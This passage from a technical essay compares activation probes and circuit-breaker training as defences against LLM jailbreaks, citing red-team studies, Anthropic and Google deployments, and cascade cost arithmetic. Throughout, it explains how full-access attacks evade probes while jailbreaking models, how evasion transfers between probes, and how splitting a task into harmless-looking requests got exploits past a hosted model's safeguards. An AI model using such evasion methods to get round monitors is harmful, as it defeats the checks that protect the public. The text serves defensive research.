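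Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as broken if any of 20 answers was harmful. With one answer per request, their attack success rate was 57% on Mistral and 52% on Llama-3. They used the HarmBench judge, which tends to score RR's half-finished answers too highly, but they read 20 answers it had marked as successes and found only one mistake. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. Poor judging therefore can't explain the failure of circuit breakers.

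The same attack also reached 100% ASR on three models without a circuit breaker. With that much access and that many tries, RR made no difference to the final ASR, though it may have slowed the attack.

Bailey and colleagues attacked probes with full access to both the model and the probe. Their attacks often cut the probe's recall from 100% to 0% while jailbreaking Llama-3-8B about 90% of the time. When they retrained the probe after every attack, the attacker still got past it after more than 70 rounds.

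Attackers did less well with text prompts, even though they could see the model's output probabilities and the probe's scores. Recall fell for every probe, but probes that scored the model's answer still caught some attacks, and fewer jailbreaks worked. The test used only 20 requests, so its exact percentages don't mean much.

### What evasion costs the attacker in quality

An attacker can fairly easily get a model to comply while keeping a probe's score low if any harmful answer will do. Bailey and colleagues also tried a task with a checkable result, writing database queries in SQL. They trained probes to detect SQL in the output of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and then attacked those probes. Almost all the answers still contained SQL, and the probes missed nearly all of it. But fewer of the queries gave the right result when run on a test database, and the error rate grew with the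 number of layers in which the attack had to hide the SQL.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar loss for two attacks that hide harmful content from text classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly without the attacks, but 49% and 32.3% under them. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Someone who asked a model in that state for a synthesis route would get many wrong steps. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

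Attackers also seem able to move the activations only so far. Bailey and colleagues tried to turn them almost at right angles to their original direction without changing the model's output, and failed. Once the activations differed as much as those of two unrelated texts, the output was mostly incoherent. RR uses the same effect when it turns harmful activations to a right angle. An attacker who only has to evade a probe can make a much smaller change.

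These results favour probes that cover many layers and score the answer. They don't show how much the loss of quality protects against real misuse, because a 2-billion-parameter model has little ability to spare and many harmful requests are easier than writing correct SQL.

### A shared weakness

Bailey and colleagues also jailbroke the RR version of Llama-3 on 95% of requests, without trying to evade any probe. Many of the prompt-scoring probes they had trained on that model's activations caught none of these attacks. Most probes had kept high recall against the same kind of attack on the ordinary Llama-3, so the drop seems to come from what an attacker has to do to get past RR. The pattern was similar for a model with latent adversarial training, a related method that teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations.

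The most likely explanation is that RR relies on a harmfulness classifier inside the model, as Roger had supposed, and that hiding a request from this classifier also hides it from a probe. This would explain why the jailbroken model writes coherent text, since RR only scrambles activations that the classifier flags as harmful. It also explains RR's failure better than Nasr and colleagues do. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of known attacks and don't generalise to new ones, but RR doesn't train on attacks.

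There were two exceptions. Probes that scored the answer still flagged these jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, although the scores had moved much closer to those of harmless text. A detector of unusual activations in the prompt also did better on the RR model than on the ordinary one, probably because RR makes harmful activations more unusual. Attackers who also targeted these monitors could fool them, but the jailbreaks then worked on somewhat fewer requests (still over 75%).

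This weakens Hendrycks's argument, which relies on the poor record of detectors. If RR has to recognise harm before it can disrupt it, that record is also evidence against RR. RR may still recognise harm better than detectors do, as the head-to-head test suggests, but we have little reason to think that it avoids their problem.

### What a full-access attack says about a hosted model

Most users of a commercial chatbot can't see the weights of the model or the probe. Schwinn and Geisler call the access their attack assumes unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, and consider it relevant mainly to models with public weights. Their attack, like the strongest ones from Bailey and colleagues, gives the model input vectors that don't correspond to any text. Chat users can't do this because they can only send text.

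Attacks with full access to a model show that it can give a harmful answer while its activations look harmless, so even a good probe can miss harmful answers. Whether an attacker who can only chat with the model could find such a case depends on what the company keeps secret.

Hiding the probe gives limited protection if the model is public. An attacker facing Llama-3 behind a secret probe can download the same model and practise on a substitute probe, an approach that worked against secret image detectors in 2017. Bailey and colleagues found that an attack on one kind of probe often fooled other kinds on the same model. Attacks on logistic regression worked against MLPs, and attacks on probes that scored the answer worked against those that scored the prompt, though not the other way round. An attacker can't build a substitute probe for a closed model, because its activations are out of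 reach. Bailey and colleagues left open whether evasion carries over from one model to another.

A hosted system also gives the attacker less feedback, often only whether it blocked the request. Nasr and colleagues provide some evidence on how much hiding a defence helps, from a test of MELON, a defence against prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the model processes for a user. Their attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, compared with 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. MELON isn't a probe, so the difference may not be the same for probes. In a contest with over 500 participants, people with little feedback also got past every prompt-injection defence they faced.

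Google's tests come closer to the case of an attacker who knows about the defence. Kramár and colleagues measured how often their probes missed requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further study missed 2.4% of requests disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, but 42% of those disguised by an automated red-teaming system, which wrote each prompt in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 8.7% and 21% respectively. All of these classifiers checked only the prompt, not the answer, so a user may be able to evade such a probe without knowing much about it. A full language model has the same problem to a lesser degree. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

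### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Defenders reply that a defence can be worth having even if some attack beats it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this aside and asked whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the sense that encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues took much the same view of image defences. But Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, which matters to a company that expects thousands of them and a handful of experts.

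Some evidence suggests that defenders can make these attacks slower and less successful. Bailey and colleagues kept the probe fixed and trained the model to make the probe harder to fool. Against the ordinary Llama-3, an attack with full access took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor to jailbreak 95% of requests and reduce the probe's recall to zero. After the training, it took about 10 hours and jailbroke only 35%. Ten hours of one processor's time is still cheap, so this would deter few attackers other than casual users.

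Anthropic's figures come from a more realistic setting, a hosted model behind a cascade whose first stage is a probe. The company paid red-teamers for successful attacks, and they made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. An attack counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cascade also includes a separate language model, so the probe accounts for only part of this result.

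One discovery is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. An older Anthropic system, without a probe, had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably harder to break, but the test doesn't prove it. Experts may also need less time than the bounty hunters spent. Specialists outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for an intermediate version of the system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

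Making attacks slower to find helps mainly when attackers can't reuse them. Suppose an attack takes 30 hours to find. If it works on 100 different questions, that is 18 minutes per answer. If the attacker has to start again for every question, 100 answers take 3,000 hours. Once someone publishes a reusable jailbreak, other people can use it with almost no effort. The evidence on reuse is mildly encouraging for probes. Bailey and colleagues' text attacks needed a new search for each request, and the team looked for a reusable text jailbreak that also evaded the probes but did not find one. Their reusable attacks all required the ability to alter the model's input vectors.

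The argument about attacker effort applies to circuit breakers too. RR might have made the successful attacks much slower, but none of these tests measured the slowdown. When the weights are public, though, an attacker can search on a private computer for as long as it takes. On a hosted system, every attempt passes through the operator, who can close accounts. If most of those 198,000 attempts had triggered a flag, and the operator closed an account after ten flags, an outsider would have needed nearly 20,000 accounts. This advantage comes from hosting, so a company running RR on its own servers would have it too if it could detect the attempts, which RR alone can't do.

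### Replacing a probe after an attack

Another reply is that operators can retrain and replace a hosted probe quickly, while RR requires a change to the model. The attacker in Bailey and colleagues' 70-round experiment had full access to each new probe as soon as it was ready, so the result is weaker evidence against this reply than it seems. The retrained probe also always recognised all the earlier attacks. On a hosted system, that would stop each jailbreak in circulation and force attackers to search for new ones.

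How much replacing the probe helps depends on how fast each side works. Suppose the attacker takes A hours to find a new attack, and the operator takes D hours to notice it and replace the probe. If the attacker starts a new search as soon as the old attack stops working, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction D/(A + D) of the time.

| Time to find an attack | Time to notice it and replace the probe | Share of time with a working attack |
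|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 1 day | 44% |
| 30 hours | 1 week | 85% |
| 300 hours | 1 day | 7% |
| 300 hours | 1 week | 36% |

The hard part is noticing an attack that evades the probe, because the operator has to learn of it from another detector, a paid tester or a public post. A careful attacker who tells nobody could keep using the same jailbreak for months, however fast the operator can train a new probe.

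The experiment leaves some room for optimism. Attacks on one of the two types of probe succeeded less often in later rounds, jailbreaking the model only about half the time, although the researchers attributed this to random failures in their search. They also couldn't rule out that the attacker would eventually run out of new attacks. They retrained only probes that score the prompt. Probes that score the answer were harder to fool in their other tests, so 70 rounds against those might have gone differently.

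RR takes longer to update than a probe, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Retraining RR on a small model is quick, and the operator can swap the adapters as a file. Checking the result takes longer because new adapters can alter any answer the model gives, while a new probe can only change which answers the system stops. If the model's weights are already public, the developer can't recall the old version.

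### Rebuilt and randomised detectors

A better detector might hold where a simple probe fails. The leading recent candidate is Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which Derya and Sunar built to replace JBShield. RTV summarises each prompt's alignment with the refusal direction in 15 numbers and needs no examples of jailbreaks. It had an AUC of 0.99 against the attack that beat JBShield, and it held Derya and Sunar's own best attack to a 7% success rate.

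RTV measures how unusual those numbers are with a standard calculation, the Mahalanobis distance. Bailey and colleagues had already fooled a detector that applied it to raw activations. Derya and Sunar know this. They rely on the conflict between suppressing the model's refusal and keeping the profile of a harmless prompt, and don't claim that measuring more things makes a detector safe. This conflict is a sensible reason to expect better results, and it is a specific claim that later attackers can test.

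The 7% is weaker evidence of RTV's robustness than it seems, because the attack on RTV used the same search procedure as GCG. Bailey and colleagues tried GCG against ordinary probes and failed, then succeeded with a different search. If they had tried only GCG, those probes would have looked robust too. An outside test of RTV should therefore use more than one kind of search.

To add randomness, an operator could keep several probes and choose one at random for each request, so that an attacker never knows which one to evade. But probes take so little compute that the operator might as well run them all and act if any of them flags the request. If five probes each missed half of an attacker's prompts and their errors were independent, only 3% of the prompts would get past all five, though there would also be more false alarms. If all five missed the same prompts, half would still get through.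 Bailey and colleagues' results on the same model are closer to the second case, since fooling one probe so often fooled others. Choosing at random among probes that miss the same prompts wouldn't help much either. The dropout detector for images also relied on randomness, and it failed.

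## What do AI companies deploy, and can the two be combined?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published evidence that they use probes in their products. No large developer appears to have said that it uses circuit breakers.

### Probes in commercial products

The most detailed recent account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September. The two models share weights, but Fable is public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. To stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything it classifies as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the conversation. SC Media described the same two stages when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June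 2026.

On most interfaces, when the system blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead. A false alarm therefore leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal, which makes a cautious threshold easier to tolerate.

Outside testers found the system hard to break. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It got no working exploit from Fable alone and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational, without telling Fable the target or the goal. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Neither a probe nor a circuit breaker is likely to stop this, because both rely on the model processing something harmful, and each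 part of the task was harmless by itself.

Gray Swan, the company behind the circuit-breaker paper, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. These tests covered the whole system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed.

Kramár and colleagues at Google write that their research informed the use of probes against cyberattack requests in production versions of Gemini. In its 2026 responsibility update, Google lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its protections, along with safety filters and conditional system instructions outside the model. "Safety filters" is a general term that could include a probe.

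There is less evidence about OpenAI. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI also uses two tiers for biology, with a fast classifier that detects the topic and a second that uses more compute and runs only when needed. Whether the fast classifier uses text or activations isn't public. Fable's cyber probe also escalates by topic, which may make it harder to evade, because an attacker can disguise a harmful purpose more easily than the subject of a technical answer. There seems to be no public evidence that Meta uses either method in its current products.

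### Roger's forecast about laboratories

In June 2024, Roger also gave a probability of 0.7 that within a year no laboratory would use something closer to circuit breakers than to probing and adversarial training. This prediction probably came true, but the evidence is mostly a lack of reports to the contrary. Developers seldom publish the details of their safety training, which would include any circuit breakers.

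The original form of RR would be hard for a company to use secretly, because users would notice that a jailbroken model often wrote gibberish. Later variants, such as RepBend, aim for a coherent refusal, which outsiders could not distinguish from the result of ordinary refusal training. The answer also depends on which companies count as laboratories. Gray Swan built Cygnet with circuit breakers, but Roger seems to have meant the large developers.

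Anthropic, one of those developers, has explained why it preferred a detector. In a 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues at the company considered building robustness into the model itself, such as with circuit breakers. They objected that this could have side effects on the model's performance, would be harder to patch, and would complicate an already complex training process. They did not test whether RR stops more attacks.

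### Reusing the model's own computation

Screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a cheaper detector, so they tried to reuse activations that the main model already computes. Their detectors checked only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a hosted model processes.

The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were requests for information about biological weapons, and many were disguised, for example with a cipher or a jailbreak template. The test set included about 2,500 prompts that had led a model to give harmful answers during an earlier red-teaming exercise.

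A linear probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The better version kept the same probe but combined its token scores in an exponential moving average (EMA). With s_t as the score of token t,

$$E_t=\tfrac12 s_t+\tfrac12 E_{t-1},\qquad E_0=0,$$

and the prompt's final score is the highest E_t. The newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If most tokens score 0.05, a single stray token at 0.9 raises the average to 0.475, and five such tokens in a row raise it to 0.87. For comparison, the ten-token window in the earlier example gave 0.135 and 0.475. The EMA is thus better at catching very short passages but more easily misled by stray scores.

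The EMA probe did slightly better than a classifier 2% of the main model's size, but worse than one 9% of its size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, although they call this figure illustrative because the real architecture is confidential.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of the other detector, instead of only the final one, gave no clear improvement. This is some evidence that RR didn't beat the probes simply because it trained more parameters, although RR changes the early layers and none of these versions did.

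The attackers in this study had attacked other Claude models without knowing about the probes, so the comparison with separate classifiers might change if attackers targeted the probes directly.

### A probe trained for streaming

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (ICLR 2026) extends this approach to the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers had found two ways around their older system, which checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model call chemicals by other names, such as those of food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not processed the prompt.

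The researchers therefore switched to exchange classifiers, which evaluate the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. A probe on the answer's activations takes the prompt into account automatically, because attention has already carried information from the prompt into them.

The training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm on the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

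The solution has two parts. Let ψ_t be the activations from all layers at token t, joined into one vector. The probe first averages its raw scores over a window of M = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(W\cdot\psi_{t-k}+b\big).$$

Then it weights the loss at each position by how harmful the averaged score is:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

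BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no label y, and the researchers set τ to 1. If an exchange has three positions, with averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

The loss barely penalises the probe for giving the opening of a harmful exchange a low score, but a single confident high score in a harmless exchange dominates the loss. This matches actual use, where a single flag can stop everything that follows. At run time, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which only needs to store one number between tokens.

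The researchers trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the threshold was set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, a difference that the WildChat refusal rate doesn't show. The probe performed worse when it used fewer layers.

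### The production system

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The score for an escalated exchange is then

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Anthropic ran the new system as a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic alongside the existing system. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The table compares it with earlier designs. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to most of the eight test questions about weapons.

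| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but whether refusals improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic's researchers compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that the company had reported for its original system. The cascade without a probe, however, refused even fewer requests than the new system.

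The red-team result suggests that the company could cut computation about eightfold without an obvious loss of protection. Testers found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The result can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break, because at the rate found for the cascade without a probe, testers would have a 48% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts.

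### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Anthropic's researchers cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often fail at that length. Training on long prompts is possible, but the activations don't fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The team therefore looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They tested these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, placed among public computer code in prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

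Dilution severely weakens attention pooling at this length. The token that received 43% of the weight in the earlier 200-token example would receive 0.015% in a million-token text.

One new design, MultiMax, uses no weights. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector y_j. Several trained vectors v_h, called heads, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

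$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Adding harmless tokens can't lower this score. It can raise it, though, since every extra token is another chance for a stray high value.

The design that the researchers selected for further study, the max of rolling means attention probe, is a compromise. It applies attention weights only within a window of w = 10 tokens,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

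where v_j is the token's score and α_j its attention weight, and takes the highest window average. Within ten tokens, the relevant token from the example would get 94% of the weight, however long the whole prompt is.

The table shows how these designs performed. The overall error covers nine test sets, including short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

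| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
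| Best design from an automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash checking the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

At the threshold Kramár and colleagues used, the ordinary attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most long attacks. These results don't fit their claim that the probe's weighting causes false alarms on long inputs. The EMA probe from Anthropic's study does raise false alarms on long harmless prompts, as its sensitivity to stray scores would suggest. It also flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about security.

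The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at some similar to MultiMax by itself. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. Changing the design reduced the error over 13 times as much as picking the best starting point. This suggests that a different design could also have improved HP, which uses a simple maximum over token scores.

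The paper claims that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models the researchers tested, but its table lists a higher error for that version (2.50%) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) or Pro (2.21%). The error bars are too wide to be sure of the order. The probe clearly offers similar accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and blocks those that score above the upper one, and the rest go to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also mentions a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the two figures probably come from different settings or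 are based on Flash receiving shorter prompts than average.

### What a cascade saves

The cost of a two-stage system for each request is

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2 ,$$

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ that of the second, and f the share of requests that go on to the second stage. The figures from *Constitutional Classifiers++* make a convenient example. Suppose a million exchanges arrive and one check by the large classifier costs one unit. The small classifier costs a third as much, and the cascade that used it escalated about 10% of traffic.

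| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier | almost 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The small classifier uses 77% of its cascade's compute, so cutting the first stage's compute to almost nothing saves more than sending fewer exchanges to the second stage. An all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts the cascade's total compute by a factor of 7.9, which agrees with the eightfold reduction Anthropic's researchers report. They also report a fortyfold reduction compared with the single exchange classifier, but about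 a factor of three of that comes from a newer large classifier that uses less compute.

The second stage also removes most false alarms. Of the 55,000 exchanges the probe escalates, the system refuses about 500. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would refuse all 55,000, about 110 times as many.

The drawback is that the large classifier never checks an exchange the probe classifies as safe. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the classifier can raise that above 95%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may find it easier to fool the weaker first stage. Operators can reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold low so that it escalates more exchanges, which is practical when the second stage takes little compute.

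### A probe that detects when the circuit breaker has acted

These cascades combine a probe with a text classifier. A probe could also work with a circuit breaker, most simply as an alarm. RR makes the activations on harmful text much longer, so an operator could measure their length at each token and act when it is far above the normal range. This requires running only the retrained model, whereas the cosine similarity that Zou and colleagues used to study the effect would require running the original model too, which takes about twice the compute.

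When the probe flags an attack, the system can replace the circuit breaker's garbled text with a clear refusal and record the attempt, so that the operator can close the accounts of users who keep trying.

False alarms from this probe would do less harm than those from an ordinary harmfulness probe. If the circuit breaker has fired on a harmless request, the answer is probably already incoherent, so replacing it with a refusal does no further harm. The operator could also send the request to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable's blocked requests.

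However, such an alarm would not stop the most dangerous jailbreaks, because they succeed by keeping the circuit breaker from firing. Its main benefits would be cleaner output and a record of failed attacks. It might also shorten partial answers when the circuit breaker acts late. Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement.

### Do they fail on the same attacks?

To catch attacks that get past RR, an operator would need a probe that still recognises harm in them. Hendrycks suggested in 2024 that the two defences might be stacked. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If defence 1 misses a share m₁ of attacks, defence 2 misses m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

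$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)} .$$

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is perfect. Even a moderate correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of combining them.

The head-to-head test gives a rough range for the combined ASR. On Llama-3, the MLP probe missed about a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks, and RR's average ASR was 3.1%. If the probe also missed about a fifth of the attacks that beat RR, stacking the two would lower the ASR to about 0.65%. If it missed all of them, the ASR would stay at 3.1%.

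Stacking the two defences also adds false refusals. RR and the probe each added 4 percentage points of refusals on WildChat, so together they could add 8 if they wrongly refused different prompts. A fair test would raise the probe's threshold, train a milder version of RR, or do both, until the pair refused no more WildChat prompts than either defence alone.

The evidence on whether the two defences fail independently is mixed. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks that beat RR also evaded many probes applied to the prompt, but probes applied to the answer still flagged them until attackers targeted those probes as well. An operator who wants to combine the two should therefore apply the probe to the answer. The operator also has to train the probe on the RR model's activations, because RR changes them.

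A text classifier may be a better partner for a probe than RR is. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku-based classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers tuned the weights on the same test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so tuning explains little of the gain. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the probe, and an attacker who targets both detectors could make their errors more alike.

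RR and a text classifier might complement each other too, since one depends on the model's internal processing and the other on the finished text. To find out, researchers could collect the attacks that get past RR and measure what share of them each detector catches. Testing the detectors on all attacks would mostly measure how well they catch attacks that RR already stops.

### Latency, thresholds and updates

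RR adds no delay once the developer has merged its adapters into the weights. Probes on the answer add almost none, because they score each token as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier has to process the token afterwards. In a cascade, only escalated requests wait for the second stage.

A detector is easier to adjust than RR. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around harmful cyber requests, within which its classifiers also block some harmless ones as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider margin while the company works on reducing false positives. RR has no such control after training. A developer could try scaling the adapter, replacing W + BA with W + sBA for some s below 1, but would have to test every setting, because halving the disruption to activations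 would not necessarily halve the protection.

Detectors also let a company offer one model under several sets of rules, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. A company using RR could do this by loading a different adapter for each group of users, but it would have to test each version as a separate model.

A company may want to change its safeguards often, as Anthropic did in 2026. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it. For biology, Anthropic started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow harmless uses. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a weaker model answered even the question "What is protein?", though Anthropic later fixed this.

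In November 2026, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Many of these changes may have affected only the text classifier. Like RR, a probe has to be retrained for every new model, whereas a company can carry a text classifier over from one model to the next.

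### Records of attacks

A probe scores every exchange, and an operator can store the scores and search them later. This helps investigators find an attack spread over many conversations, such as the split tasks that Trajectory Labs used. RR leaves no record unless the operator adds an alarm.

Stored conversations raise privacy problems, particularly for businesses that pay for their data not to be kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system in which the customer controls the cloud storage that holds the data used to detect misuse. Anthropic argues that it needs to monitor traffic because some attackers use stolen customer accounts, which are otherwise hard to detect.

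A model can also flag harmful conversations itself. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported 1% false positive rate. More false alarms are acceptable in this system than in a detector that blocks answers, because it only flags conversations for later review.

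### When the weights are public

Most of these advantages depend on the developer hosting the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, each user decides what else to run alongside the model. The table shows what a user who wants harmful answers must do to remove each defence.

| What the developer publishes | To remove the probe | To remove RR |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with RR as a separate adapter file | Don't run it | Don't load the file |
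| The model with RR merged in, where the original is also public | Don't run it | Download the original |
| The model with RR merged in, where the original was never public | Don't run it | Retrain the model or find a jailbreak |

RR has a clear advantage only in the last case, and even there it mainly adds work for the attacker. The attacker can't subtract the adapter without knowing the original weights, but can try to fine-tune the disruption away or use the full-access attacks that succeeded against the published RR models. Both of those models belong in the middle row. A developer who wants RR to survive publication therefore has to apply it before the first release and keep the original weights secret.

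A probe can still be useful for an open model, because many people use such models through companies that host them. The developer could publish a probe with the weights, and a host could run it with almost no extra computation. But attackers could then test their attacks on an exact copy of the probe. A host can avoid this by training its own probe and keeping it secret, although attackers could still test their attacks on a substitute.
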